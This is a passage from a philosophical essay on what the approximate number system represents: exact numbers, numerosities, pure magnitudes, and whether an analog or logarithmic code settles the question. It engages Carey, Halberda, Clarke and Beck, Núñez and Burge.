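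Some subjects do fall to chance on hard comparisons. Halberda reports this for many children in one of his studies with Lisa Feigenson, and he attributes it to discouragement after a long run of very difficult trials. His explanation is plausible, and he has since found that the order of easy and hard trials affects how well children do. But the explanation also makes his claim hard to refute, because if every drop to chance counts as a lapse of attention or motivation, no failure could show that the ANS itself has reached a limit.

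Halberda is right that Carey's premise is too strong as she states it, but a weaker premise holds, which is that the ANS distinguishes eight from nine only on average over many occasions, while an adult who counts distinguishes them every time. When someone looks at eight dots, about 25 percent of the model's estimates are closer to eight than to any other whole number. When the same person looks at nine dots, about 19 percent are. An estimate near eight is therefore slightly better evidence of eight dots than of nine, and someone who had only that one estimate could not tell which it was.

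Beck changed his mind about this argument. In a paper before 2015, he described numbers that are too close together as simply indiscriminable, and in 2015 he endorsed Carey's reasoning. By 2021, he and Clarke were calling her arguments unsound.

### The next number

Carey's other argument is about the successor function, the operation of adding one that generates the natural numbers. Four and five differ by the same amount as five and six, but the ANS treats five and six as more alike. Carey concludes that the ANS obscures the successor function.

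The model predicts this difference, with 78 percent correct for 4 against 5 and 74 percent for 5 against 6. But its average estimates for four, five and six are evenly spaced, and only the noise around them grows. Five and six can therefore be harder to tell apart than four and five even though both steps are represented as the same size. In the rival model, which has a logarithmic scale and constant noise, the steps do shrink. So how well people discriminate numbers can't by itself show that the ANS gets the size of the step wrong.

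Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, make a stronger case that doesn't depend on similarity. They picture the states of the ANS as lines whose lengths are roughly proportional to the sizes of sets. No length has a next length, just as 1/2 has no next rational number. Lengths also don't capture one-to-one correspondence, which is a relation between individual things, such as cups and saucers, because a length doesn't preserve the individuals that went into it. Twenty cups and twenty saucers might produce slightly different lengths, while twenty cups and twenty-one saucers might produce the same one.

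Many psychologists think that children come to understand number words by attaching them to ANS estimates, so that "seven" first means roughly the quantity the ANS estimates for seven things. Carey and Barner call this the Approximate Origins Hypothesis, and they argue against it by describing how slowly children learn what number words mean. Middle-class American children can recite numbers up to about ten soon after they turn two, but they don't know what the words mean. They learn the meaning of "one", then "two" some months later, then "three" and sometimes "four". At about three and a half or four, they work out how to use counting to produce any number of objects they can count to. About half of the children who have just reached this stage still don't know that adding one object to four makes five. Children don't show that they understand that every number has a successor until around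 five and a half.

In a study published in 2017, Carey, Shusterman and colleagues directly tested the link between number words and estimates. They trained 60 children who had recently reached the counting stage to say which of two pictures showed "ten" animals. The other picture showed 3, 5, 7, 15, 20 or 30. After every child had learned the answers for the training pictures, the researchers showed them new animals in new arrangements, with the same ratios as before.

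| Test comparison | Children who chose the set of ten |
|---|---|
| 10 against 7 | 40 percent |
| 10 against 15 | 52 percent |
| 10 against 20 | 52 percent |
| 10 against 30 | 50 percent |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Children of this age can easily see the difference between 10 and 30, yet they did no better on that comparison than on 10 versus 15. Apparently they had learned something about the particular training pictures and did not take "ten" to mean how many animals they saw.

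Adults have a similar problem with large numbers. Carey and Barner describe experiments in which adults estimated the number of dots in displays of up to about 350. When the experimenters said that the largest display would have 750 dots, people raised all their estimates except those for small groups. People seem to map number words onto the approximate number system as a whole scale that can stretch or shrink, with few words tied to particular estimates.

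These results are strong evidence against the view that number words get their meanings from the ANS, but much weaker evidence about what the ANS represents. Someone who grew up with Celsius can feel how warm a room is but have no idea whether it is 60 or 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Carey and Barner use the same two scales to illustrate how hard symbols are to use until people connect them with magnitudes. They also accept that analog representations can have numerical content, and decline to side with researchers who would reserve the word "number" for symbols.

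People might get exact numbers from another innate source. In *Number Nativism* (2024), Sam Clarke, Beck's co-author, defends the view that humans innately represent exact natural numbers such as seven and eleven, perhaps by combining innate representations of one, two and three. "Innate" here means unlearned, not necessarily present at birth.

The evidence from other cultures is mixed. One study found that speakers of Tsimane, an Amazonian language, matched quantities exactly only up to the highest number word they knew. But Brian Butterworth and colleagues found that Australian children from two communities whose languages have few number words could identify quantities up to nine and recall them later. In a separate task, the children matched the number of counters exactly to the number of tones they heard. They did no worse than English-speaking children. Clarke's positive case rests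 on the Tolerance Principle, a proposed limit on how many exceptions to a grammatical rule children will accept. He argues that children could hardly apply such a limit without exact numbers.

If Clarke is right, Carey is wrong that representations of exact numbers come only from counting. But Clarke agrees that the ANS is imprecise and treats these exact representations as separate from it, so his view doesn't help decide what the ANS represents.

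### Núñez's stricter standard

In *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez goes further than Carey and denies that the ANS has anything to do with number. He coins the word "quantical" for the quantitative abilities humans share with other species, and reserves "numerical" for exact, symbolic cognition. By his standard, grasping seven means treating it as a different category from six and eight, not just as something that usually differs from them.

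Núñez compares number to snowboarding. Snowboarders need a sense of balance, which evolved, but nobody would call a toddler's walking an early form of snowboarding. People also had to invent boards, warm clothing and ski lifts. In the same way, he argues, rough discrimination of quantities evolved, and culture turned it into number by adding language and symbols. Nieder (2017) replied that the number faculty emerges from biological systems, as the faculty of language does, and keeps their characteristics.

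The snowboarding comparison illustrates well that the ANS could not have evolved for arithmetic, but it doesn't settle what the ANS represents. Although balance isn't about snowboards, an estimate that rises and falls with how many dots there are might still be about how many there are.

Núñez lists seven typical properties of number, and the ANS has some of them to a degree. For example, it seems to work across sight and hearing, and it puts quantities in order. Clarke and Beck cite experiments in which children combine and compare its estimates in rough addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. But it clearly lacks exactness and symbols. Núñez defines a number as an "exact symbolic quantifier", so for him the lack of either is enough to show that the ANS doesn't represent number. That definition is demanding. The Sun had eight planets before anyone had a word or a sign for eight,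 and a system for representing number would have to track this fact about the planets rather than the sign.

Clarke and Beck also complain that "quantical" covers too much. In a study by Joshua Plotnik and colleagues, elephants smelled two covered buckets of sunflower seeds and usually chose the one with more. Their choices followed Weber's law. The elephants might have estimated how many seeds there were, or just gone to the stronger smell. Researchers would want to know which, but "quantical" applies to both abilities because both are imprecise and concern quantity. Núñez could divide the category further, but he would then need a name for imprecise sensitivity to how many things there are, and it is hard to see why that name should exclude number.

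Carey thought it "a merely terminological matter" whether to reserve the word "number" for the natural numbers or use it more widely. Barth and Shusterman doubt that the choice is harmless. A researcher who uses the same word for rough estimates and natural numbers can easily overlook what a child has to learn to get from a rough estimate to the number seven.

### The sensitivity principles

Premise 3 of the argument from imprecision is that a system can represent something only if it is sensitive to that thing's essential properties. Clarke and Beck call this the sensitivity principle. They distinguish a strong version, which requires sensitivity to all of the essential properties, from a weak version, which requires sensitivity only to some of them.

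The strong version makes the argument valid, but it has unacceptable consequences. Water is essentially H₂O, yet people wanted glasses of water long before anyone knew any chemistry. People can want a gold watch without being able to tell gold from fool's gold. The strong version also implies that nobody ever sees how far away anything is. Between any two distances there is a third, and this seems to be essential to distance, but the visual system can't register such fine gradations. Its motion detectors don't distinguish smooth movement from a series of small jumps, so Christmas lights that come on one after another look like a single moving light.

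The distance example is more useful here than the one about water. People who know no chemistry can still refer to water because they drink it, wash in it and talk to others who know more about it, but an infant has no such contact with the number eight. Distance is a closer match because a perceptual system estimates it with errors that follow Weber's law, just as the ANS does with number. Someone who can barely tell 80 centimeters from 81 still sees distances, so anyone who holds the ANS to a stricter standard has to explain why number is different.

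An imprecise system might be unable to represent natural numbers because exactness is part of what makes something a natural number, and a system must be sensitive to the properties that define what it represents. Clarke and Beck reply that this argument relies on the controversial idea that things have such definitions. They add that the most plausible form of the principle, which they draw from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, applies only to thinking of something in terms of its definition. A person might have to understand that eight has a successor to think of it as a natural number, but this doesn't rule out representing eight in some other way.

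The weak version is more plausible, and according to Clarke and Beck the ANS satisfies it. They cite the dumbbell effect, which suggests that the system responds to number's second-order character, meaning that number depends on how things are divided into items. If the skeptics' alternative explanations of that effect fail, the ANS is sensitive to at least one essential property of number.

That removes an objection without proving the conclusion. A kitchen scale responds to mass, which is an essential property of gold, but it doesn't represent gold. Clarke and Beck admit that they have no general theory of content to explain what else is needed. The weak principle also leaves open when a system can represent something despite being insensitive to its remaining essential properties, a question that Gross, Kowalsky and Burge have addressed.

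### Eight, or roughly eight

Rejecting the strong principle doesn't settle what a particular ANS estimate represents. An infant who sees nine dots might form an estimate centered on eight. Clarke and Beck hold that the infant and a counting adult can represent the same number in different ways. But an adult who sees the nine dots would be wrong to think that there are exactly eight and right to think that there are roughly eight. Ball argues from this difference that "eight" and "roughly eight" are different contents, rather than the same content presented differently, because one can be true while the other is false.

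Halberda thinks the approximate number system does represent exact values. In his view, it produces a precise estimate together with a separate signal of how far to trust it. He asks the reader to stand several steps from a wall, close both eyes, and walk slowly toward it. With each step, the distance gets harder to judge, and the reader's growing nervousness reflects this. The reader still expects to hit the wall at one definite moment, without knowing when, rather than to sink into it gradually as if their body were blurred. Halberda concludes that the spread in the brain's estimate of distance represents uncertainty about a single true value, and he thinks the same is true of number.

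The walk shows that adults believe their bodies are in one place. That belief could come from what they know about bodies and walls rather than from their estimate of distance. Halberda leaves open whether the commitment to one true value is built into the system or learned. Children do better when a test begins with easy comparisons and works up to hard ones, which is evidence that confidence affects performance. But a system with approximate contents could also be more confident at some times than at others.

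If the ANS had exact contents, it would also be wrong most of the time. In the model, only about one in ten estimates of a group of 20 dots is closer to 20 than to any other whole number. Halberda can accept this, because the accompanying signal indicates that the estimate is probably off. But this is an odd result for a system that serves animals well, and it seems more natural to say that an estimate of 19 for 20 dots is nearly right.

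Ball proposed that the ANS represents a range. An estimate centered on eight might mean "between seven and nine", which is true of nine dots. In the model, that is roughly the range within one standard deviation of eight, while two standard deviations would give "between five and eleven". But nothing in the subject's behavior favors either range. If discrimination declines smoothly, as Halberda argues, the range has no obvious cutoff.

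Lyons (2021) argues in *Contents of the approximate number system* that the system's contents are themselves approximate, and that they concern natural numbers and ratios among them. On such a view, the content of the infant's estimate could be "about eight", which fits nine dots well, eleven less well and thirty not at all, without a sharp boundary. The drawback is that an estimate is no longer simply true or false. Ball anticipates that Clarke and Beck could reply that ANS estimates are accurate to a greater or lesser degree, but he suggests that it may then be indeterminate which property the system represents. That is a real drawback, but perception of distance appears to have it too.

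Clarke and Beck allow in a footnote that the ANS might represent ranges of numbers. In *Number Nativism*, Clarke treats the imprecision as at least partly a feature of what the ANS represents. One of his reasons is that adults may guess "forty" for 40 dots in one setting and for 20 dots in another, although they can easily tell 20 from 40. This is a weak reason, because the flexible link between number words and estimates would explain the guesses equally well. Clarke also lists Halberda among those who give the ANS imprecise contents, in his case a probability distribution. Halberda says nearly the opposite in his chapter, that the distribution represents uncertainty about one precise value.

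### Which premise to give up

Carey has to restrict premise 3 to having the concept of a natural number. If it applied to representing numbers in any way at all, it would also imply that people cannot see distances. The restricted premise is much more reasonable, since someone who has no idea that each number has a next one hardly understands what natural numbers are. The conclusion is then that the ANS does not by itself give anyone that concept. The absence of a successor function and the children's failure with "ten" both support this conclusion, and Clarke and Beck do not need to deny it.

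If Núñez applies the same standard to every quantity, he has to conclude that people don't perceive duration or distance either. He could avoid this by holding number to a higher standard, but he would need a reason other than his definition of the word. The best reason would be a theory on which numbers don't exist apart from symbols. He would have to defend that theory separately, and it has trouble explaining how there could be eight planets before anyone had symbols for numbers.

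Clarke and Beck should give up the idea that an infant's estimate and an adult's exact thought differ only in how they represent the same number. Ball's example of nine dots shows that one can be true while the other is false. Clarke and Beck can still say that both are about natural numbers, with the adult's thought representing them exactly and the infant's estimate approximately. Lyons's version of this view fits the smooth decline in accuracy better than fixed ranges or exact values do.

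An approximate estimate might represent something other than a natural number. Exactness and the successor function distinguish the natural numbers from fractions and continuous quantities, and the ANS is insensitive to these two properties. Even if its estimates concern items, as the dumbbell effect suggests, "about eight items" could refer to a point on a continuous scale just as well as to a whole number.

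## Numerosities and pure magnitudes as alternatives to number

An estimate of "about eight items" might not represent the number eight. The two best-known alternatives to number are numerosities, which psychologists often mention but rarely define, and pure magnitudes, which come from an ancient Greek theory of ratios and are precisely defined.

### What "numerosity" means

Researchers who study the approximate number system (ANS) tend to write "numerosity" instead of "number". Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), called "numerosity" "a hedge term used to apply to number-like properties". Clarke and Beck suspect that researchers avoid "number" because they assume the ANS doesn't strictly represent numbers. They found hardly any accounts of what it represents instead.

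The psychologists Barth and Shusterman say this misreads their field. In their usage, a numerosity is a property of a stimulus, such as an array of dots or a string of sounds, not a special kind of content. It is larger when there are more dots or sounds. A "numerosity representation" is shorthand for a mental representation of number that refers to how many items the stimulus contains. They want to keep the word "numerosity" because "number" can mean a numeral, the number of things someone is looking at, or an object that mathematicians study.

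Clarke and Beck's complaint therefore applies only to people who use "numerosity" to mean something other than number. Barth and Shusterman aren't certain that all their colleagues use the word as they do, and they agree that the field should settle what it means.

"Numerosity" could also be defined more definitely as a magnitude, with numbers as the scale that people invented to measure it. Mountains had heights before anyone invented the meter, and a room can contain as many chairs as people even if nobody there can count. They can find out by sitting down and checking whether anyone is left standing or any chair is empty. On this definition, infants could represent numerosities without representing numbers. This position is coherent, but it is closer to the usual view than it sounds. Psychologists who say that infants represent number usually mean that infants represent what the scale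 measures, not that they have the scale.

### "Distancosity" and the shared referent

Clarke and Beck object mainly that substituting numerosity for number applies a double standard. People also perceive distance, duration and weight imprecisely, yet nobody concludes that they perceive "distancosity", "durationosity" or "weightosity" instead.

Clarke and Beck themselves propose that ANS estimates and the number concepts of an adult who can count have the same referents under different modes of presentation. In Frege's standard example, "Hesperus" (the evening star) and "Phosphorus" (the morning star) both refer to Venus, but it took an astronomical discovery to show that they did. Clarke and Beck also borrow a perceptual example from Peacocke. You can know a piano's length in feet and inches, look straight at a wall, and still not know whether the piano would fit along it. Even if the two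 lengths are the same, you grasp that length differently when you see it than when you know it in feet and inches.

If that is right, the ANS could refer to eight without supplying anything like the concept of eight that children learn from counting. In a longer paper on pure magnitudes, Buijsman had suggested that an ANS that represents number could link directly to written numerals, whereas one that represents something else would have to bridge a gap. Clarke and Beck reply that the gap exists even if the ANS represents number.

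So far this shows only that number could be the shared referent. Clarke and Beck think that the leading theories of content aren't fine-grained enough to show that it is, so they favor referents that science already recognizes. They model this argument on a case that Burge discusses, in which a frog sees a fly. Whenever the frog sees a fly, it also sees a collection of undetached fly parts, so its behavior can't show which of the two its visual system represents. But biologists explain what frogs need and do in terms of flies, which is a reason to choose flies. Biologists also use numbers, but not numerosities, in their explanations.

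In *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, Brown rejects this preference because psychologists study minds that are often wrong about what exists. Scientists once believed in phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things. Others failed to distinguish heat from temperature, and children similarly confuse weight with density. Brown also thinks there is no real double standard, because color and smell already have an uncertain relationship to anything in physics or chemistry, so one could equally call color "wavelength-osity". A confused representation could refer to different things in different contexts, have no determinate referent, or not refer at all.

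Brown suggests that the ANS might confuse number with density or size. It might respond to number when few other cues are available, as when someone compares tones with dots, but give number too little weight in other situations. It would then pass tests that match sounds to dots, but researchers who assumed that it simply represents number would make bad predictions about those other situations.

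That is a real possibility, and we can't rule it out just because we prefer scientifically respectable referents. But researchers base the claim that children confuse weight with density on particular mistakes that children make. Brown recommends looking for similar mistakes in reasoning that uses the ANS. The biases from area and spacing don't yet count as such mistakes, because a system that represents number and combines noisy cues would show them too.

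If "eight" and "roughly eight" are different contents, as Ball argues, the shared-referent proposal also needs adjusting. Clarke and Beck can then claim only that both contents concern numbers, which defenders of pure magnitudes deny.

### What a pure magnitude is

The Pythagoreans discovered that no two whole numbers have the same ratio as the diagonal and side of a square. In modern terms, √2 is irrational. The mathematician Eudoxus responded with a theory of ratios that didn't depend on whole-number ratios, and Euclid reported it in his *Elements*. Clarke and Beck describe the theory as covering both continuous magnitudes, such as lengths and weights, and discrete ones, such as the natural numbers. Pure magnitudes are the general kind that includes both. Burge conjectured that the Greeks had "articulated and formalized basic animal and childhood capacities".

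Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, defend this conjecture against Clarke and Beck. Four conditions characterize pure magnitudes:

- They occur in ratios.
- They can be added, and neither order nor grouping affects the sum, so a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).
- Any two of them, a and b, are either equal or differ by a third magnitude c, so that a = b + c or b = a + c.
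- None of them has a successor, meaning a next magnitude after it.

The natural numbers and lengths both satisfy the first three conditions. The last condition distinguishes pure magnitudes from the natural numbers. Nothing in the theory picks out a smallest step, so it contains no operation like "add one", but this doesn't require pure magnitudes to be continuous.

One pure magnitude can measure both a weight and a collection. If a 2-kilogram bag of rice is the standard for weight and a box of four eggs is the standard for eggs, then a 6-kilogram sack of rice balances three bags and twelve eggs fill three boxes. Each is in the ratio 3 to 1 to its standard, so the same pure magnitude measures both. Someone who represented only this magnitude would know how the sack compares with the bag or how the twelve eggs compare with the box, but wouldn't know from this that rice can be divided almost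 anywhere while eggs come in whole units.

Eudoxus also needed a way to say that two ratios are equal when no whole numbers express them, so he defined equality by comparing multiples. The ratio of a to b equals the ratio of c to d if, for every pair of whole numbers m and n, m copies of a are larger than, equal to or smaller than n copies of b exactly when the same is true of m copies of c and n copies of d. In a square, for example, five diagonals are slightly longer than seven sides, and twelve diagonals are slightly shorter than seventeen sides. No whole number of diagonals equals a whole number of sides, but the full set of these comparisons determines the ratio.

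This definition uses whole numbers to count the copies, so a mathematician must count to apply it. An animal would not need the definition to represent pure magnitudes, just as it does not need Euclid's geometry to see that one branch is longer than another.

### The argument from economy

The case for pure magnitudes is that they explain the behavior while attributing less to the animal. ANS judgments depend on ratios, and pure magnitudes stand in ratios to one another. They can also be compared and added, so they can explain how an animal picks the larger of two groups, or roughly combines two groups, without assuming that it counts or has any concept of a next number. Gross and colleagues conclude that pure magnitudes are preferable to numbers because they give a more parsimonious explanation.

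With the same amount of noise, the standard model of noisy estimates predicts the same accuracy for comparing 16 grams with 8 grams as for comparing 16 dots with 8 dots, and the model doesn't require whole numbers. A psychologist who knew only the accuracy scores for different ratios couldn't tell whether the subject had been looking at separate items.

Ball argues in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations* that a system might represent the sizes of collections without representing them as discrete, if it only performed operations that also make sense for continuous magnitudes, such as comparison, addition and subtraction. Sensitivity to one-to-one pairing or to successors would be evidence that a system represents numbers specifically, but there is little sign that the ANS has either. Clarke and Beck also cite rough multiplication and division, but these may not help their case much, since doubling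 a length makes as much sense as doubling a group of dots. Multiplying one length by another, however, gives an area and not another length. If infants could multiply two estimates and get a third of the same kind, that would require more structure than the four conditions provide.

Economy is a weaker reason to choose between these views than it first appears, because Clarke and Beck don't credit animals with counting either. They say that ANS estimates refer to numbers imprecisely and nonconceptually, and an animal could have such estimates without being able to count. Both sides can therefore attribute the same abilities to the animal and disagree only about how specific the content of its estimates is.

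Attributing more specific content sometimes gives a better explanation. A smoke alarm's signal carries the information that something in the room has changed. This description is less demanding than "there is smoke", but it doesn't explain why the alarm doesn't respond to a change in the lighting. Similarly, if ANS estimates apply only to collections of items, "how many" explains that restriction and "how much, in some sense" does not. Gross and colleagues could reply that the restriction comes from the system's inputs, and that its estimates have a more general content. Whether this is right depends on what would justify the more specific attribution.

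### Contact with numbers

Clarke and Beck justify the attribution partly by analogy with water and gold, which people can think about while knowing nothing of their chemistry. Gross and colleagues object that such cases depend on special conditions, which the ANS doesn't meet. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. The ANS is insensitive to features that are essential to the natural numbers, such as having successors.
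2. When someone represents a thing despite such insensitivity, this normally depends either on causal contact with the thing or on reliance on other speakers.
3. Numbers are abstract, so the ANS can't be in causal contact with them.
4. Infants and animals have no speakers to rely on when they estimate how many things there are.
5. So the usual reasons for attributing a representation despite insensitivity don't apply to the ANS.

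Water is an example of causal contact and gold of reliance on others, since a buyer who can't recognize gold can still use the word with the meaning it has for jewelers and chemists. On this argument, distance might differ from number because an animal moves through distances, and a greater distance changes the light that reaches its eyes and the effort of walking. Clarke and Beck's comparison with distance therefore doesn't by itself show that imprecise estimates of eight dots refer to the number eight.

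They have a good answer to step 3, though. They compare seeing things as eight to seeing an apple as red. Redness is abstract too, but red things affect the eyes in a distinctive way. Eight dots can likewise have different effects from six, and a bird with eight chicks to feed has more work than it would with six. If effects like these count as causal contact with a property, the ANS has such contact.

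But the same eight chicks also have a pure magnitude relative to one chick, and the bird's contact with them doesn't settle which of the two properties its estimate represents. Words raise a similar problem. Someone who learns "tiger" from a tiger is also in contact with a mammal and an animal, so contact alone can't explain why the word means only tigers. The explanation has to include how people use the word. For the ANS, it would have to include how the system uses its estimates, but most of those uses fit both properties.

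Pure magnitudes are also abstract, so the argument might seem to count equally against them. Gross and colleagues can reply that they need no special conditions, because the ANS does respond to ratios, sums and differences. This advantage is only partial, because a ratio of 9 to 8 is as exact as the number nine, and the ANS doesn't reliably distinguish it from a ratio of 10 to 9. Defenders of pure magnitudes have to attribute this to limited resolution, as Clarke and Beck do for number, but can add that no improvement in resolution would give the system a successor function.

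### Decks, suits and guests

Clarke and Beck's direct objection to pure magnitudes is based on number being second-order, meaning that a count, unlike a weight, depends on a choice of items. The experiments with joined dots suggest that ANS estimates are like counts in this respect. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* (2026) attributes the effect of joining the dots to the way people group what they see. Some pure magnitudes belong to collections, but others belong to things like lengths, which don't depend on a choice of items. Clarke and Beck conclude that pure magnitudes as a general kind are "poorly suited" to capture what the ANS represents.

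Defenders of pure magnitudes reply that a pure magnitude applied to a collection also depends on how the collection is divided into items. Suppose a full deck of cards is compared with a half deck that includes all four suits. The ratio is 2 to 1 if the items are cards and 1 to 1 if they are suits, while the ratio of the decks' weights is 2 to 1 either way. So anyone who measures a deck as a collection has to choose the items first, even if they only want a ratio and never assign the deck a number.

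The word "half" works in the same way, since it means the same in "half the cake" and "half the guests". Finding half the guests, unlike finding half the cake, requires knowing whether the guests are people or couples. That requirement comes from "the guests", so it doesn't show that "half" applies only to collections. Clarke and Beck's conclusion doesn't follow for the same reason, because the ANS may need to divide a scene into items to apply its estimates even if the estimates themselves represent a more general kind of quantity.

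So the objection doesn't show that pure magnitudes are the wrong kind of content, but their defenders still need evidence that the ANS uses the same representations for areas, durations and other amounts that don't come in items. We know that "half" is general because people use it for cakes as well as guests. If the ANS used its estimates only for collections, there would be little reason to call their content general.

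Matthews and Chesney (2015) asked college students to choose the larger of two fractions. In some trials, one fraction was shown as the ratio between two groups of dots and the other as the ratio between the areas of two circles. The students succeeded, they answered too quickly to have counted the dots, and their errors followed Weber's law. Clarke and Beck take this as evidence that the ANS represents ratios of whole numbers. But the theory of pure magnitudes was designed for just this kind of comparison, and the circles were not divided into units, so the result arguably fits Burge's view better than theirs. A similar result from infants or animals would be more convincing, because college students have studied fractions and may have converted each ratio into a rough numerical value.

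### Imprecise units, comparisons and multitudes

Buijsman also accepts that the ANS represents pure magnitudes, and he explains why its estimates are approximate by locating the imprecision in the unit of measurement. Suppose an internal state stands for "8 units", but the unit could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2 items. The state then covers 6.4 to 9.6 items, and a state for "16 units" covers 12.8 to 19.2. The range doubles when the quantity doubles, as Weber's law requires. However, this imprecision would cause mistakes in comparing two groups only if the unit differed between them. If both estimates used the same unit, the group with more items would always come out larger.

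Buijsman thinks this explanation favors pure magnitudes over natural numbers because a centimeter and an inch are equally good units of length, while the natural numbers have only one possible unit, the number 1. Clarke and Beck doubt that 1 is the only possible unit, since people buy bagels by the dozen. They add that even if a single natural number can't be indeterminate, a range of natural numbers can be. Their answer seems right on this point, because imprecise units would explain approximate estimates equally well whether someone measured in items or in pure magnitudes.

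José Luis Bermúdez, in *The number sense does not represent numbers, but cardinality comparisons* (2021), thinks the experiments support something weaker than either view. In most of them, subjects respond to whether two collections have the same number of members. Pairing off the members, as with the people and the chairs, is enough to define "the same number" without mentioning numbers. A system that represented only the results of such comparisons wouldn't represent eight or nine, and would have nothing to add or subtract.

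That last feature is also the main difficulty for the proposal. Children can judge roughly whether two groups of dots together outnumber a third, and it's hard to see how they could do this without combining a value for each group. Adults can also press a key about twenty times without counting, even when no second collection is in view. Comparisons may be enough to explain why infants look longer at 16 dots after seeing 8, but they don't seem to explain everything the ANS does.

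The philosopher Oliver Marshall favors multitudes. Euclid called a number "a multitude composed of units", and a multitude in this sense is just some things taken together, such as the eggs in a nest. The idea is attractive because a bird could perceive the eggs as many or few without having any relation to an abstract object called eight. But as Clarke and Beck point out about collections, representing one is not the same as representing how many members it has. Likewise, an animal could keep track of the eggs in its nest without representing how many there are. If "many or few" comes in finer degrees, so that eight eggs look more numerous than four and less numerous than sixteen, then the estimate does concern how many eggs there are, and it is still an open question what the estimate represents.

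### The sizes of collections and the numbers of arithmetic

Much of this dispute rests on the assumption that the size of a collection is a number. Opfer, Samuels and colleagues (2021), in *Unwarranted philosophical assumptions in research on ANS*, call an assumption of this kind the identity thesis and criticize Clarke and Beck for relying on it. The assumption is widespread in research on numerical cognition but contentious among philosophers of mathematics. Eggs can be eight in number. The number eight is even and is the cube of two, but it would be odd to say either of those things about the eggs' property of being eight in number.

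Structuralists about mathematics hold that a natural number is only a position in a sequence. Eight is the position between seven and nine, and it has no nature beyond its relations to the other positions. On this view, people can use that position to say how many eggs are in a clutch, but the size of the clutch is distinct from the position. If structuralists are right, the ANS could represent how many eggs there are without representing the numbers of arithmetic. Clarke and Beck's claim that it represents numbers "of a sort familiar from the math class" would then be false, although they could keep most of their arguments against the skeptics.

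Giving up the identity thesis would also help Carey answer Burge's charge of inconsistency. For a structuralist, the size of an eight-member set differs from the successor of seven, so a child who could estimate the first might know nothing about the second.

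## Whether an analog or logarithmic code settles which numbers are represented

Several arguments try to infer what an estimate such as "about eight items" represents from the physical form it takes in the brain. If the approximate number system (ANS) encodes its estimates in something like the height of a column of mercury, perhaps they stand for points on a continuous line instead of whole numbers. If its scale is logarithmic, perhaps it represents only ratios.

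### What makes a format analog

In *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, Maley defines a representation of a quantity as analog if the amount of some property it has, such as height, specifies the quantity, and that amount always rises or always falls as the quantity increases. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because the mercury rises with the temperature. When a digital thermometer goes from 33 to 34, its digits change, but they don't represent the higher temperature by being larger.

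An analog code can be discrete, though people often use "analog" and "continuous" interchangeably. The second hand on many watches jumps once a second, so it has only 60 positions, and each one represents every moment until the next jump. Maley still counts it as analog, because a position further round the dial stands for a later time.

The psychologist Susan Carey compared ANS representations to lines of different lengths. A line for three contains a line for two, much as a photograph of a dog contains a photograph of its ears. Clarke (2020), in *Beyond the icon*, agrees that the format is analog but doubts that it works like a picture. Whether an analog representation has such parts depends on the property that carries the information. A length contains shorter lengths, but a neuron's firing rate of 70 times a second doesn't contain a rate of 10 times a second. If the ANS uses firing rates,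 its symbol for three doesn't contain a symbol for two.

### From Weber's law to an analog code

The main evidence that the ANS has an analog format is Weber's law. Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, explains the connection with a soccer match. The scorekeeper has a bucket for each team and pours in a glass of water for every goal. One team's glass holds between 200 and 280 milliliters and the other's between 220 and 300. At 2–1, the winner's bucket holds at least 400 milliliters and the loser's at most 300, so the winner's bucket is always fuller. At 4–3, the winner's bucket could hold as little as 800 milliliters and the loser's as much as 900. The chance of a mistake depends on the ratio of the scores.

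The example works because each team keeps the same glass for the whole match. If a glass is 10 percent too big, the total is 10 percent too big after any number of goals, so the error grows in proportion to the score. If every glassful varied independently, many errors would cancel, and the typical error would grow only with the square root of the score. After 100 glassfuls, each off by about 10 percent, the total would be off by about 1 percent. So an analog code produces Weber's law only if the noise affects all the units in an estimate alike, or otherwise grows in proportion to the total.

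Clarke, following Jacob Beck, points out that the buckets would work just as well with scoops of marbles as with water, which is more or less continuous. In the brain, the number of marbles might correspond to the number of neurons in some group that fire above a threshold. Since a discrete code could also produce Weber's law, the law is not evidence that the code is continuous.

It doesn't strictly prove that the code is analog either. A computer could store each number as digits and add a random error, proportional to the number, before every comparison. That seems a contrived design for a brain, and Clarke presents the analog format only as the best available explanation. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer provided some support for it in 1967, when they found that adults take longer to say which of two written digits is larger when the digits are close, such as 8 and 9. The adults could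 read both digits well, so the difficulty must come from how they represent the numbers afterward.

### A linear or a logarithmic scale

In the standard model of noisy estimates, the average estimates for 8, 12 and 16 dots lie at 8, 12 and 16 on an evenly spaced scale, and the noise grows with the number. A logarithmic code puts each number n at the position ln n, its natural logarithm, and has the same noise σ everywhere. Discriminability is then

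d = |ln n₁ − ln n₂| / (σ√2)

Subtracting the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their ratio, so only the ratio matters. The table compares a linear code with a w of 0.2 and a logarithmic code with a σ of 0.2.

| Comparison | Linear code: d | Linear code: errors | Logarithmic code: d | Logarithmic code: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 against 8 | 0.47 | 31.9 percent | 0.47 | 31.8 percent |
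| 8 against 12 | 1.39 | 8.3 percent | 1.43 | 7.6 percent |
| 8 against 16 | 2.24 | 1.3 percent | 2.45 | 0.7 percent |
| 8 against 80 | 4.48 | 0.0004 percent | 8.14 | practically none |

The codes differ most for 8 against 80, but subjects would make too few errors there for an experimenter to tell them apart. The codes are also hard to separate for closer numbers, because the noise isn't known in advance and has to be estimated from the subject's errors. Raising σ to 0.22 in the logarithmic code makes it match the linear one almost exactly for 8 against 16. For 8 against 12, it then predicts 9.6 percent errors, while the linear code predicts 8.3 percent. Detecting that difference would take around two thousand trials of 8 against 12 alone.

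Arithmetic looks like a better test. A system with a linear scale can add two estimates by putting two lengths end to end, but on a logarithmic scale the same operation multiplies them. On a slide rule, for example, the distances for 8 and 8 together reach 64. If children use a logarithmic scale to judge whether two groups of dots together outnumber a third, they would have to undo the compression before adding, or get the answer in some less direct way.

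But infants and children can also compare ratios, which a logarithmic scale makes easy because the distance between two numbers' positions gives their ratio. Each code makes one of these abilities simple to explain and the other harder, so we can't tell from these abilities which code the ANS uses.

### What the tuning of number neurons adds

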